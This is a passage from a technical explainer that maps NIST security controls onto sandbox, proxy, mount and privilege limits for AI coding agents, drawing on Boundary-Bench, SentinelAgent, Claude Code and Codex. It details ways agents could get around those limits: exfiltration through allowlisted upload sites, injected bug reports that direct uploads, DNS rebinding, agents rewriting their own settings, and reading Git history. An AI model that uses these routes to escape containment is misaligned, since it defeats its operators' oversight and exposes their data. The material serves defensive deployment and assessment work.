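| Filesystem | SC-7(21) | Isolate chosen parts of the system behind boundaries | High |
| Filesystem, privilege | CM-5(1) | Enforce automatically who may change the system, and keep records | High |
| Privilege | AC-6 | Give each account only the access its work needs | Moderate, high |
| Privilege | AC-6(2) | Use ordinary accounts for ordinary work | Moderate, high |
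| Privilege | AC-6(3) | Limit the use of privileged commands over a network | High |
| Privilege | AC-6(5) | Restrict administrator accounts to chosen people or roles | Moderate, high |
| Privilege | AC-6(10) | Stop ordinary users from running administrator functions | Moderate, high |

The table lists six base controls and nine enhancements. All fifteen are in NIST's high baseline, which may explain the name *NIST-derived high*. Eleven are also in the moderate baseline, and the other four are exclusive to high.

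SP 800-53B supports grouping controls by purpose in this way. NIST recommends that organizations think in terms of "capabilities", because a security requirement seldom depends on one control. An assessor who looks at the network axis as a whole, instead of listing passes and failures entry by entry, can ask whether the agent is able to reach an unapproved server, which is what the contractor wants to know.

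### Where the mapping falls short

Davidovich and colleagues write that their mapping "is not a compliance claim", and that the three levels are not a certified deployment configuration. They are right to warn readers, because the name of the strictest level could mislead them. Someone who knows NIST's low, moderate and high baselines could easily mistake *control*, *non-root* and *NIST-derived high* for those baselines.

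The *non-root* level does not correspond to the moderate baseline. Moderate includes SC-7(5) and SC-7(8), so a moderate system needs deny by default and a proxy, while an agent at the *non-root* level has an open network. A company could run an agent as an ordinary user and filter its traffic somewhere else, such as the office gateway, but the agent's network would then be restricted and the *non-root* level would no longer describe its setup. On the network axis, the payroll contractor's moderate system is closer to *NIST-derived high*, so the *non-root* results would be the wrong ones for estimating how moderate controls would affect the contractor's agent.

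*NIST-derived high* also differs from NIST's high baseline, which contains 46 controls and enhancements in the access control family alone. Boundary-Bench draws on eight of them. Even within AC-6, the mapping leaves out three enhancements that the moderate baseline includes: AC-6(1), on authorizing access to security functions; AC-6(7), on reviewing privileges; and AC-6(9), on logging the use of privileged functions.

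The levels also have no axis for the audit, identity and incident response families, although every security baseline, even low, includes event logging (AU-2) and user identification (IA-2). An agent could run at the strictest level under a developer's borrowed login, without anyone reading a log of its actions. The omission matters little to the experiment, because logging would hardly affect whether an agent completes its task, but an organization that copied the level into production would have to add those controls itself.

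The match between mechanism and control is also uneven, especially on the filesystem axis. Boundary-Bench's mounts prevent writing but not reading, so they protect against tampering but not disclosure, as Davidovich and colleagues state. Yet the mapping for this axis includes SC-4, which NIST lists among the controls that support only confidentiality. It also includes AC-4(4), on the flow of encrypted information, although a read-only mount neither decrypts nor inspects anything. If the contractor left the salary files readable to the agent's account, these mounts would not stop the agent from opening them.

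Two other entries fit only in part. SC-7(8) calls for an authenticated proxy. The agent cannot bypass the Boundary-Bench proxy, but that does not mean the proxy is authenticated, so an assessor would have to check authentication separately. CM-5(1) covers automatic enforcement and audit records, and a read-only mount provides the enforcement but not necessarily the records.

The mapping also omits some controls that seem to fit well. At the strictest level, Boundary-Bench sets a kernel flag so that no program the agent starts can gain more privilege than the agent has. This is very close to AC-6(8), privilege levels for code execution. CM-7(6), on confined environments with limited privileges, would be another natural candidate. Neither control is in any NIST baseline, so an organization that selected its controls from the high baseline would miss both.

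None of this undermines Boundary-Bench as a measurement of how much restrictions hinder an agent, because a refused connection has the same effect whether the rule is labeled SC-7(5) or something else. The labels matter to a security officer who wants to cite the experiment in a security plan. That officer can use the network and privilege entries with few changes, but should redo the filesystem entries from the controls' full text.

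### A different threat, a different list

Davidovich and colleagues began with restrictions that companies already place on software and asked which controls lay behind them. Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, began with federal systems in which one agent delegates work to another, sometimes across organizations, and arrived at a largely different list of controls. In one of the paper's examples, an intake agent at one agency passes a benefits claim to a contractor's records agent, which queries a medical database run by a third company. If the claim is wrongly denied, the agency needs to know who authorized each step and where the process went wrong.

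The threats therefore concern the chain of agents, and include a compromised agent, someone who intercepts messages between agents, two agents that coordinate secretly, and a task whose purpose drifts a little at each handover. SentinelAgent counters them with a central service, made of ordinary software, that issues a signed token for each delegation. An agent can pass on only rights it has. In Patil's walkthrough, an intake agent is allowed to read records and query eligibility, and it gives a records agent only the right to read records. When the records agent tries to send data to an outside address, the service blocks the call because the token doesn't cover it.

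Patil's selection rule was to include every control that bears on at least one operation in such a chain, such as issuing a token, calling a tool or revoking a delegation. Controls that concern only people or only network equipment were left out, for instance PE-2, on physical access. The result is 20 controls in nine families:

- access control: AC-2 through AC-6, and AC-17;
- audit: AU-2, AU-3, AU-6, AU-12;
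- identification and authentication: IA-2, IA-8, IA-9;
- system and communications protection: SC-7, SC-8;
- one each from assessment (CA-7), incident response (IR-4), program management (PM-25), acquisition (SA-9) and system integrity (SI-4).

Of Patil's 20 controls, only AC-3, AC-4, AC-6 and SC-7 also appear in the Boundary-Bench mapping. Seven of the 20 cover audit and identity, which have no axis in Boundary-Bench. Patil's emphasis on them makes sense, because it is much harder to establish which agent did something when several are at work.

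Even the shared controls lead to different settings. For AC-4, Boundary-Bench uses read-only mounts, while SentinelAgent keeps personal information away from agents with low trust. For SC-7, Boundary-Bench uses an allowlist of domains, while SentinelAgent uses rules for delegation between agencies. A reader who knows only that two deployments "implement AC-4" therefore knows very little about what their agents can do.

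Patil's list needs checking before anyone relies on it. It labels PM-25 "Insider Threat", but in SP 800-53B that title belongs to PM-12, and PM-25 covers minimizing personal information in testing, training and research. The list is also less complete than the rule implies. SentinelAgent keeps a tamper-evident record of each chain so that investigators can reconstruct it, yet the list omits AU-9, on protecting audit information, and AU-10, on non-repudiation (making it impossible to deny an action convincingly). Someone else applying the same rule would probably pick a somewhat different set.

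Patil's tests offer some evidence about which requirements can become runtime rules. They covered 516 simulated scenarios, 150 of them attacks. Checking each agent's calls and outputs against fixed lists blocked all 150 attacks and none of the 366 harmless scenarios. Another check used keywords and a small language model to assess whether a delegated task still served the original purpose. On its own, it caught only 13% of attacks when attackers paraphrased carefully. One of Patil's ambiguous examples is an instruction to "compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations", which could describe community support or a sale of data to insurers.

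The perfect score deserves caution, because Patil designed both the lists and the attacks and used simple labels instead of real outputs. The difference between the two kinds of check is more believable and agrees with Koch's criteria. Before a call happens, a program can check whether it is on a list, but the purpose of a task often depends on facts missing from its description.

For the payroll contractor with one agent and one repository, the Boundary-Bench controls are the more useful starting point. If the contractor adds a second agent to review the first one's changes, it will also need something like IA-9, which Patil applies to authentication between agents. Otherwise the repository server could accept an approval the first agent wrote for its own changes.

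## Enforcing network limits with a proxy and a firewall

The payroll contractor chose a proxy and a firewall rule to enforce its allowlist. Boundary-Bench uses the same combination at its *NIST-derived high* level, and Davidovich and colleagues describe it in enough detail to trace a single request.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the payroll agent works in a Boundary-Bench environment and runs a script that downloads a library from pypi.org, the public index of Python packages.

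1. The script opens a connection. Many programs read a proxy's address from a setting such as `HTTPS_PROXY` and connect to that address. Others try to connect straight to the website.
2. The firewall checks which user account the connection belongs to. If the agent's account is trying to leave the machine directly, the firewall rejects the connection, and the script gets a "connection refused" error.
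3. If the script has connected to the proxy, the proxy compares the requested domain with the allowlist. It answers a request for an unlisted domain with HTTP 403, the standard web code for "forbidden".
4. For a listed domain, the proxy looks up the numerical IP address behind the name and checks that too. Some addresses are off limits even when the name is on the list.
5. The proxy connects to pypi.org and passes the data back to the script.

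The proxy runs on the same machine as the agent. It listens on the loopback address, which a computer uses to reach itself, so the script's request doesn't leave the machine until the proxy approves it.

The proxy runs as root and the agent runs as an ordinary user, so the firewall can distinguish their traffic by account. If the proxy ran under the agent's account, the firewall rule would either block the proxy as well or allow traffic from every program the agent starts. The separate account also protects the proxy from tampering, since an ordinary Linux user can't stop or alter root's programs. Coder, a company that sells development environments, lists an agent's ability to kill other processes as a weakness of one of its own isolation methods.

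Child processes inherit the agent's account, so the firewall rule covers them too. If the agent's script starts an installer and the installer starts Git, the same rule applies to all three.

The firewall also has to handle traffic other than web requests. Programs usually look up domain names over UDP, a different protocol from the one most web connections use, and a program can hide data in the name it looks up. Coder notes that data can leak over UDP with the same isolation method. Boundary-Bench rejects any traffic that bypasses the proxy, and programs that use the proxy can let it look up domain names for them. But tools without proxy support can't connect at all.

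An agent that became root could delete the firewall rule and stop the proxy, so the network limit holds only if the agent cannot become root. An organization can reduce this dependence by putting the filter on another machine. SC-7(13), as copied in Open Security Architecture's *SC-07 Boundary Protection*, goes further and requires physically separate subnetworks for the security tools an organization names. No baseline includes this requirement, and a proxy on the agent's own machine would not satisfy it.

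### What is on the allowlist

Most of the 205 domains that Boundary-Bench took from Claude Code on the web are where developers get code and tools, such as GitHub, the package indexes of the main programming languages, Ubuntu's servers and the large cloud providers. When a run starts, the software adds the harness vendor's server to the list, such as chatgpt.com for Codex, because the harness runs inside the restricted environment.

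An entry such as `pypi.org` matches only that exact name. An entry that begins with an asterisk, such as `*.amazonaws.com`, matches every name with that ending, at any depth. One such entry can allow more destinations than the other 204 entries combined.

Davidovich and colleagues went through the benchmark's own solutions and found that 36 of the 89 tasks need at least one outside domain. Those tasks use 30 different domains, nine of which were already on the list. The researchers left out the other 21 to avoid fitting the list to the test. A company is in a similar position when it has to set a policy before it knows what its agents will do. The contractor knows its task, so it could use the same method to write its list, by finding which domains its existing build scripts contact and deciding whether to allow each one.

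### Addresses that stay closed

The Boundary-Bench rules always refuse two kinds of address, whatever names are on the allowlist.

The cloud-metadata endpoint is an address (169.254.169.254 on most large clouds) where a rented machine can request information about itself. The response can include temporary credentials for the customer's cloud account. An agent that obtained them could use the customer's storage or databases from inside an environment meant to contain it.

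The other kind is private addresses, which organizations use for machines on their internal networks. Internal services often have weaker protection than public ones, because their owners assume outsiders can't reach them.

Checking the domain name alone would not block access to these addresses. If the employee database is hosted on Amazon's cloud, its name may well end in `amazonaws.com` while its address is private. The wildcard entry would allow the name, and the proxy would refuse the connection only at the second check. An attacker who controls a permitted domain could also point it at a private address.

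Such an attacker could also change the address between the check and the connection, which is known as DNS rebinding. Codex has an optional local proxy with a similar check, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes it as a "best-effort" measure that reduces the risk without eliminating it. To prevent rebinding, a proxy would have to connect to the exact address it checked. OpenAI recommends that anyone who expects hostile DNS servers also control traffic at a lower layer.

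The contractor can't copy the ban on private addresses unchanged, because its repository server and package index are probably on the internal network. It needs exceptions for only the addresses of those two servers. Codex accepts an exact IP address as an exception. It also has a setting that opens private addresses more widely, which would be quicker to configure but could let the agent reach other internal machines.

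### Network controls in Claude Code and Codex

The vendors of coding agents have built similar controls into their products. The table compares three versions, according to the vendors' documentation.

| Product | Where the filter runs | Default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud | A proxy between the agent's virtual machine and the internet | Anthropic's list of package registries and other developer sites | Each user, for personal environments; an Owner, for shared ones |
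| Codex in OpenAI's cloud | OpenAI's cloud | No internet access after setup | Whoever configures the environment |
| Codex on the user's computer | The operating system's sandbox, with an optional local proxy | No network access for commands | The user, within any limits administrators set |

Anthropic runs each Claude Code cloud session in a fresh virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. As of November 2026, a new environment starts at the network access level Limited, with an option that allows package managers. A user can remove Anthropic's default domains, add others, or switch to None or Full. Owners, the top administrators of a customer's account, can create shared environments that members can't edit. But they can't apply one allowlist to every member's personal environments, so the contractor couldn't rely on Anthropic's settings alone to limit all its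 developers to three domains.

Some traffic in Anthropic's cloud doesn't pass through the allowlist. Connectors, which link the agent to outside services, send their traffic through Anthropic's servers. GitHub traffic goes through a separate proxy. If a user stores a key for an outside service, sessions can normally reach that service even when the chosen network access level would otherwise exclude it. An assessor who tested only the allowlist would miss these routes.

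The GitHub proxy answers API requests only for repositories attached to the session, whereas a domain allowlist can only permit or block GitHub as a whole. The proxy also keeps the user's real GitHub credentials outside the virtual machine.

OpenAI's Codex has a stricter default. In OpenAI's cloud, setup scripts have full internet access to install what the project needs, but the agent then works offline unless the user has enabled access. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, users can choose an empty allowlist, a preset of about 70 domains for common dependencies, or unrestricted access. OpenAI also removes stored secrets before the agent starts.

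On a user's own computer, Codex blocks network access for the commands it runs and asks for approval when one needs it. Turning on network access does not turn on the proxy, and without the proxy, commands can connect anywhere, so someone who wants an allowlist has to enable both. As in Anthropic's cloud, the network rules cover only part of the product, because connectors and browser tools have their own controls, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*.

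Administrators can restrict these choices with a managed configuration file. In the example OpenAI published from its own use of Codex, the file permits Microsoft's login server and OpenAI's domains and blocks pastebin.com, a site for sharing text. Unfamiliar domains require approval. Claude Code has a comparable setting for local use that makes it ignore domains that users or projects add, according to brewpirate's *Network & Proxy*, an unofficial copy of the documentation.

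All three defaults fit SC-7(5), but Codex starts with no exceptions, while Claude Code's cloud version starts with well over a hundred. Codex's default is safer against leaks, but Claude Code's lets an agent install a missing library without asking anyone, which is probably what most developers want. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent takes a similar approach to Claude Code's, running behind a firewall with a recommended allowlist.

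Vendors also change these controls. In July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the GitHub proxy let the agent push code only to the branch it was working on. By November, the documentation stated that the proxy doesn't limit which branches a push can update and told users to set that limit on GitHub. It also no longer listed content filtering or a record of requested hostnames among the security proxy's functions, though Anthropic may have changed only the description. If the contractor's security plan cites a vendor's default, someone should recheck that default after each update.

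### Destinations and content

An allowlist limits where an agent can send data but not what it sends, so an agent can leak data through any permitted site that accepts uploads. Boundary-Bench's allowlist includes gist.github.com, where anyone with a GitHub account can publish text, and a Datadog server that receives customers' log data. It also includes all of Amazon's cloud storage through `*.amazonaws.com`. An attacker could rent storage there and hide instructions in a web page or bug report telling the agent to upload the salary files to it. The proxy would forward the upload because the domain is approved.

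PromptArmor, a security vendor, also warns that commonly allowlisted domains can be used to exfiltrate data. It sells protection against this problem, but agent vendors agree on the main point. OpenAI cautions in its Codex documentation that domain rules don't determine whether an allowed destination is trustworthy.

The same weakness applies to data coming in. Boundary-Bench's list excludes Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. One of the benchmark's tasks needs a model from there, but Davidovich and colleagues showed that the task could still be solved by downloading identical files from Amazon's storage. They were looking for a legitimate way to finish the task, but an agent could fetch malicious software the same way.

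A proxy could also examine the content, but encryption usually prevents this. When a program requests an HTTPS page through an ordinary proxy, it gives the proxy the domain name and then sets up an encrypted connection with the website, which the proxy relays but can't decrypt. The proxy can record that the agent contacted github.com and how much data passed in each direction, but not which repository the agent used or whether the upload contained code or salaries.

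To read encrypted traffic, the proxy has to end the agent's encrypted connection, inspect the request, and open a second encrypted connection to the website. The agent's machine must be set up to trust certificates that the proxy issues, or its programs will reject the connection. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes a proxy that works this way, though it decrypts requests to add credentials. The agent holds a substitute token, which the proxy replaces with the real key before forwarding the request. An attacker who took over the agent's environment would get only tokens that don't work elsewhere.

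A proxy that inspects traffic can read every password and document that passes through it, so compromising it would do more harm than compromising an ordinary proxy. Inspection can also force an organization to loosen other limits. On a Mac, some common developer tools can't verify an inspecting proxy's certificates from inside Claude Code's sandbox unless the user enables a weaker form of network isolation, and PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* notes that this setting could allow data exfiltration.

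Codex's cloud version has a simpler content rule. A user can restrict the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS web requests, which normally retrieve information, and block POST and the other types that normally send it. OpenAI gives the example of a bug report containing a command that posts the latest code change to an outside server. The allowlist would stop the command unless that server was on it, while the restriction on request types would stop it either way. A program could still send data out by putting it in the address of a page it retrieves. The restriction also blocks some ordinary work, including pushing code to GitHub over HTTPS.

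SC-7(10), the catalogue's enhancement on exfiltration, also requires an organization to run exfiltration tests at a frequency it chooses. Because no baseline includes SC-7(10), a system can meet even the high baseline when no one has tested whether data can be smuggled out through an approved domain. The contractor could run such a test with little effort by putting invented salaries in the agent's environment and trying to get them out through the repository server and the package index. If either attempt worked, the contractor could restrict the agent's account on that server, for example by removing its right to create projects or publish packages.

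No firewall can block the agent's connection to the model provider without stopping the agent. Whenever the agent reads a file, the harness sends the contents to the provider as part of the model's next input. The contractor therefore has to rely on its agreement with the provider and on keeping sensitive files out of the agent's reach.

### Whether a loopback proxy is "authenticated"

SC-7(8), one of the controls behind Boundary-Bench's network axis, requires an organization to route chosen traffic "through authenticated proxy servers at managed interfaces". "Authenticated" is ambiguous here because the sentence doesn't specify who must prove their identity to whom.

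It could mean that the proxy proves its identity to the programs that use it. On a large network, this prevents an impostor from collecting other people's traffic. On a single machine the danger is smaller, because the agent can't replace root's proxy while that proxy is running. If the proxy crashed, the agent could start its own in the same place, but the replacement would run under the agent's account, so the firewall would still reject its outside connections.

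The phrase could also mean that users must prove their identity to the proxy before it forwards anything. In Boundary-Bench's published design, the proxy accepts requests without a password, token or certificate. The firewall identifies the agent's account, but only to decide whether to reject a direct connection. An assessor who reads the control this way should not accept the loopback proxy as it stands.

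For one agent on a disposable machine, the missing step makes little difference, since nearly all the requests come from that agent. It would matter more if the contractor ran the coding agent and a reviewing agent behind the same proxy. The log would record a request for a forbidden domain but might not identify which agent made it. The contractor could fix this by giving each agent its own token and having the proxy check it, much as Nous Research's proxy already uses tokens in place of real keys. Each token would have to be in a file that the other agent's account can't read.

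## Enforcing filesystem and privilege limits, and checking that every limit holds

Root can undo file limits as easily as network limits, so a policy's filesystem axis depends on its privilege axis. Boundary-Bench tests these limits before every run because any of them can be missing from a machine without anyone noticing.

### Read-only mounts

Boundary-Bench uses read-only bind mounts to limit what an agent can change. A bind mount can attach a directory at its existing location with separate settings, so an administrator can attach `/usr` to itself and mark the new mount read-only. The kernel then refuses any attempt to create, change or delete a file through that mount, even by the file's owner. Root can't write there either without first changing the mount.

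At the *NIST-derived high* level, Davidovich and colleagues make these directories read-only:

- `/usr`, `/bin`, `/sbin`, `/lib`, `/lib64` and `/opt`, which hold programs and code libraries;
- `/etc`, which holds system settings and the list of user accounts;
- `/boot`, which holds the kernel and startup files;
- `/var` and `/srv`, which hold logs, records of installed packages and data for services;
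- `/root` and `/home`, the users' home directories.

The agent can still write to:

- its working directories, `/app` and `/workspace`;
- the scratch areas `/tmp` and `/dev/shm`;
- a few directories inside its home directory: `~/.cache`, `~/.config`, `~/.local` and the harness's own, such as `~/.claude` or `~/.codex`.

A refused write returns the error code EROFS, which most programs display as "Read-only file system".

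The harness needs its own directory to work, but that directory can also contain its settings. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, reports that all three agents it examined could rewrite their own settings when run in a mode that bypasses permission checks. This matters little in Boundary-Bench, where the limits don't depend on the harness and every trial gets a fresh sandbox, but on a developer's computer an agent could loosen the rules for the next session. The payroll contractor could prevent this by mounting the settings file read-only and leaving the rest of the directory writable.

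A mount can also protect a single directory. In an experiment in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a container makes `.github/workflows` read-only, independently of the policy that checks the agent's tool calls. GitHub automatically runs commands in that directory's files, so an agent that changed a file could run commands outside the container.

The contractor needs a similar mount for its rule that the agent may add tests but not edit existing ones. File permissions alone don't work well, because on Linux an account that can add files to a directory can normally delete the files already in it. The agent could delete an old test and write a weaker one under the same name. The contractor can mount the directory of existing tests read-only and give the agent another directory for new ones.

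A mount applies the same rule for the whole run. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine that decides path by path and takes into account what the agent has already read. Its policy for system files protects paths such as `/etc/passwd` and everything in `/usr/bin`, but it separately lists protected files that a task must edit. The agent can change those only if it hasn't yet handled data that the policy classes as untrusted or too sensitive. If the payroll agent had to edit a file in `/etc`, it could do so before reading a stranger's bug report but not afterwards. This would allow some tasks that a blanket mount makes impossible. However, unlike a mount, the engine has to keep an accurate record of what the agent has read.

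### Reading stays open

The Boundary-Bench mounts do not limit reading. *AuthorityLens* (2026), an audit of what agent system components can do, found that a component with read-only mounts could still obtain the machine's login records, including the account, terminal and time.

The mounts only partly cover AC-4, the control on information flow. They stop the agent from putting an altered program in `/usr/bin` for others to run, but once the agent has read a file, only the network rules limit where the data can go.

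The mounts fit SC-4, which covers leaks through shared resources, less well because Boundary-Bench keeps `/tmp` and `/dev/shm` writable, and programs can use both to pass data to one another. The fresh sandbox does more to meet SC-4 than the mounts do, because the agent can't find anything left over from earlier work.

If the agent runs under an account without read permission for the old salary files, it can't open them directly, but the repository also stores their history, and Git can print an old version of a file with one command. The safest solution is to give the agent a copy of the repository without the files or their history.

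Credentials need the same care because, according to *Ring-0 by Default*, agents keep them in environment variables and configuration files, where any process under the same account can read them. A dedicated account for the agent doesn't help if the harness uses that account too. The secure Claude Code setup in Apache's guide prevents the agent from reading `~/.aws/`, where Amazon's tools store cloud credentials. Keeping credentials out of the agent's environment is better still. In *How we contain Claude across products*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's reasoning that "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated".

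### Removing privileges one at a time

The *non-root* level has three main privilege limits, and *NIST-derived high* adds three more.

| Limit | What it closes | *Non-root* | *NIST-derived high* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated user and group | Working as root from the start | Yes | Yes |
| No `sudo` entry | Running a single command as root | Yes | Yes |
| Locked root password | Switching to the root account with `su` | Yes | Yes |
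| `no_new_privs` | Starting a program that gains extra rights as it launches | No | Yes |
| Empty capability bounding set | Gaining any of root's separate powers | No | Yes |
| Setuid bits removed | Running a file with its owner's rights | No | Yes |

A setuid bit is a mark on a program file that makes the program run with the rights of the file's owner, often root, not those of the user who starts it. `sudo` and `su` work this way. When an ordinary user runs `sudo`, it starts as root and then checks whether that user has an entry in its configuration. At the *non-root* level the check fails, but a program with root's rights has still run, and a bug in it could give the agent those rights.

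Once a process has the `no_new_privs` flag, neither it nor any program it starts can gain rights through a setuid bit. In its discussion of AC-6(8), NIST warns that programs running with elevated privileges may indirectly give users greater privileges than the organization assigned.

Removing the setuid bits is still useful because the flag covers only the agent's process and its descendants. A program that another service started for the agent would not have the flag. Removing the bits stops the program from gaining special rights, whichever process starts it.

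Linux also divides root's power into capabilities, such as `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, which covers mounting, and `CAP_NET_ADMIN`, which covers firewall rules. A process's bounding set limits the capabilities it can gain by starting a program. If the set is empty, even a program launched as root would gain none. Davidovich and colleagues report that attempts to mount a filesystem, change a firewall rule or open a raw socket (for building network packets by hand) then fail with the error EPERM, "Operation not permitted".

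Neither `no_new_privs` nor an empty bounding set removes capabilities that a process already has. In *AuthorityLens*, for example, read-only mounts blocked ordinary writes and deletions, but a component that had started as root with `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` could still register a scheduled job and change a process's root directory. The audit therefore distinguishes read-only file access from read-only authority. Switching to an ordinary user solves this problem in Boundary-Bench, because Linux normally clears a process's capabilities when it gives up the root account.

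These mechanisms fit most of the AC-6 enhancements in the mapping well. The exception is AC-6(3), which restricts privileged commands run over a network, whereas `sudo` and `su` run locally. The firewall rule that blocks the hosting company's management ports fits AC-6(3) better.

### One installation at three levels

Suppose the payroll agent is running on Ubuntu, needs the database program SQLite, and runs `apt-get install sqlite3`. The installer has to download the package, copy its files into `/usr`, and record the installation in `/var`.

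- At the *control* level, the agent is root and the installation succeeds.
- At the *non-root* level, the installer can reach Ubuntu's servers, but only root may write to its records in `/var`. The kernel returns EACCES, which the agent sees as "Permission denied". If the agent puts `sudo` in front of the command, `sudo` refuses because the account has no entry.
- At *NIST-derived high*, the write can fail with EROFS, although the kernel may check file permissions first and return EACCES again. With `sudo` in front, the command fails because `sudo` can no longer gain root's rights.

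Many of the benchmark's own solutions install software this way. Davidovich and colleagues report that at the strictest level those solutions fail with EROFS, EPERM or a blocked network request. On a Debian system, the agent might not reach the write, because the allowlist excludes Debian's servers.

Davidovich and colleagues also installed packages within the rules by downloading them from permitted servers and unpacking them under `/app`, which doesn't require root. *NIST-derived high* therefore prevents system-wide installation, but the agent can still run anything it downloads or writes in its workspace, including malware. This is hard to avoid because a coding agent's job involves running code it has just written. But malware in the workspace can't replace a system program or gain root's rights, as long as the other limits hold.

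### Isolation in Anthropic's products

Anthropic uses several kinds of isolation, depending on the product. Anthropic describes those for Claude Code, and Willison lists the others.

| Product | Isolation | What handles programs' requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on Linux | Bubblewrap | The computer's own kernel |
| Claude Code on a Mac | Seatbelt | The computer's own kernel |
| Claude.ai | gVisor | Mostly gVisor, a program that does much of a kernel's work |
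| Claude Cowork | A full virtual machine | The virtual machine's kernel |

Bubblewrap gives a program its own Linux namespaces, which are separate views of resources such as the file tree and the list of running processes. It can leave a directory out of the program's view, which prevents both reading and writing. With Seatbelt, the Mac's kernel checks a program's actions against a profile, a list of rules about what the program may do.

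On Linux, Claude Code can also use Anthropic's optional seccomp filter, which makes the kernel refuse chosen system calls (programs' requests to the kernel). The filter blocks Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Without the filter, an agent might use one of these sockets to ask a service outside the sandbox to act on its behalf.

Boundary-Bench also has seccomp filters and Landlock rules. Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a program permanently restrict itself and its child processes without being root. Davidovich and colleagues use it for network rules, though it can also restrict file access. Their software also includes `LD_PRELOAD` shims, small libraries that intercept a program's calls to standard functions. A program can bypass the shims by calling the kernel directly, so anyone who reuses the software should check that no limit depends on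 a shim alone.

Products also differ in how much of the agent they isolate. Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies to shell commands and any scripts or programs they start. It doesn't cover the harness's file tools, hooks (commands the harness runs automatically) or MCP servers (programs that give the agent extra tools). To put all of these behind one boundary, Anthropic advises users to run all of Claude Code inside its sandbox runtime or a container. The payroll contractor should do this if it relies on the sandbox to protect files, because otherwise an MCP server could still access a file that the sandbox blocks shell commands from accessing.

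### What a shared kernel leaves exposed

User accounts, mounts, namespaces, capabilities, seccomp and Landlock all rely on the same kernel, and the agent's programs constantly send it requests. If a request triggers a kernel bug, the program that sent it may be able to take over the kernel and switch off all these limits. A seccomp filter reduces the risk by blocking requests that the agent never needs, but it can't block basic ones, such as opening a file.

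gVisor handles most system calls itself and passes relatively few to the machine's kernel, so fewer kernel bugs are within reach. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who took it over would still need to break through the software that runs the virtual machine. The catalogue has an enhancement for this arrangement. In its discussion of AC-6(4), on separate processing domains, NIST gives the example of a user who has extra privileges inside a virtual machine but restricted ones on the physical machine. No baseline includes AC-6(4). SC-39, on process isolation, is in every baseline, but ordinary operating systems already satisfy it by giving each process its own memory.

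The payroll agent could therefore be root inside a virtual machine without having any rights on the developer's computer. As root it could install packages normally, but the contractor would have to filter the network from outside the virtual machine. A virtual machine can't protect files that the developer shares with it. If the developer shared a home directory containing the salary files, the agent could read them without exploiting any bug.

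A virtual machine needs more memory than bubblewrap or a container and usually takes longer to start. Either of those is probably enough for an agent that works only on the company's own code. The virtual machine's extra isolation is easier to justify for an agent that reads bug reports from strangers and runs packages from the internet.

### Testing the limits before each run

Boundary-Bench runs a set of automatic tests, called pre-flight probes, in each sandbox before the agent starts. Davidovich and colleagues use three kinds:

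- Direct probes attempt each forbidden operation, such as writing to a locked directory, and confirm that it fails.
- Adversarial probes try to get around the limits. They start one shell inside another, connect to a numerical IP address or an unusual port, and check that child processes inherit the restrictions.
- Enablement probes confirm that permitted operations still work.

Without the enablement probes, the researchers could count a broken sandbox as a failure of the agent. For example, an agent might fail its task because its workspace was read-only by mistake. If a required probe fails, Boundary-Bench discards the attempt and builds a new sandbox. The probes also delete their temporary files, so the agent starts with a clean environment.

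If Boundary-Bench can't set up one of its limits, it doesn't start the agent, which engineers call failing closed. Claude Code's sandbox fails open by default. According to Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide, if the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code displays a warning and runs commands without it. An administrator can change this with the `failIfUnavailable` setting. The default is convenient for someone trying the product at home, but a developer at the contractor could miss the warning and work for weeks without the limits described in the security plan, so the contractor should turn the setting on.

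Anthropic's documentation suggests testing the sandbox by trying to create a file called `sandbox-probe` in the home directory. If the sandbox should block writes there but the file is created, the limit is not holding. Apache's setup displays a "NO SANDBOX" warning in the terminal when a session is unprotected, but this helps only if somebody sees it.

The NIST catalogue also includes SC-7(18) on failing secure, SC-24 on failing in a known state, and SI-6 on verifying security and privacy functions. SI-6 describes the probes almost exactly. It requires an organization to test chosen functions at chosen times, alert someone to failures, and shut down, restart or take another action when something is wrong. All three controls are in the high baseline but not in Boundary-Bench's mapping, which covers the limits but not the tests. A security officer who adopts the probes could cite SI-6 for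 them.

### How the probes compare with a control assessment

SP 800-53A (NIST, 2022) has an assessment procedure for each control in the catalogue. NIST finalized the current revision in January 2022 and last updated it in August 2025 with Release 5.2.0. Each procedure divides a control into "determination statements", specific claims that an assessor can find true or false.

The probes fall under the guide's test method, which NIST defines as exercising something under specified conditions "to compare actual with expected behavior". NIST's IR 8011 series of reports covers automating such tests. Its "defect checks" compare a system's desired state with its actual state, much as the probes do.

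Some automatic checks only examine settings. Apache Magpie, a set of tools for managing agents, includes a program that reads a Codex configuration and checks, among other things, that it turns on the sandbox and turns off network access for commands. This easily catches a wrong setting, but it doesn't detect a sandbox that is turned on and doesn't work.

Boundary-Bench tests every configured restriction in every sandbox, which is more thorough than the representative sample NIST lets an assessor test at the basic level of coverage. The contractor could also test every restriction at little expense, since the probes are short programs that run without a model.

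An assessment also asks broader questions. NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021) cautions that assessments "are not about checklists, simple pass/fail results", and asks whether controls:

- are implemented correctly;
- operate as intended;
- produce the desired outcome.

Probes can provide good evidence on the first two points but much less on the third. Suppose the contractor writes a probe that tries to open an old salary file. The kernel blocks the attempt, so the probe passes. If the repository's history is still readable, the agent can get the salaries from there, so the control operates as intended without producing the desired outcome.

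The person who forgot about the history when writing the policy would probably forget it in the probes too, which is a good reason to have someone else look for gaps. The moderate baseline includes an enhancement on independent assessors, CA-2(1). The contractor could ask an assessor to use the agent's account to try to obtain the invented salaries by any route, then turn each successful route into a new adversarial probe.

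Boundary-Bench also runs its probes only once per sandbox, which is reasonable for a benchmark task with a time limit. But if the contractor kept one environment running for weeks, an administrator might remount a directory as writable to fix a problem and forget to change it back. The contractor would need to repeat the probes on a schedule and after every change to the environment, and stop the agent if any probe failed.

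## What enforcement costs: an experiment on twelve coding agents

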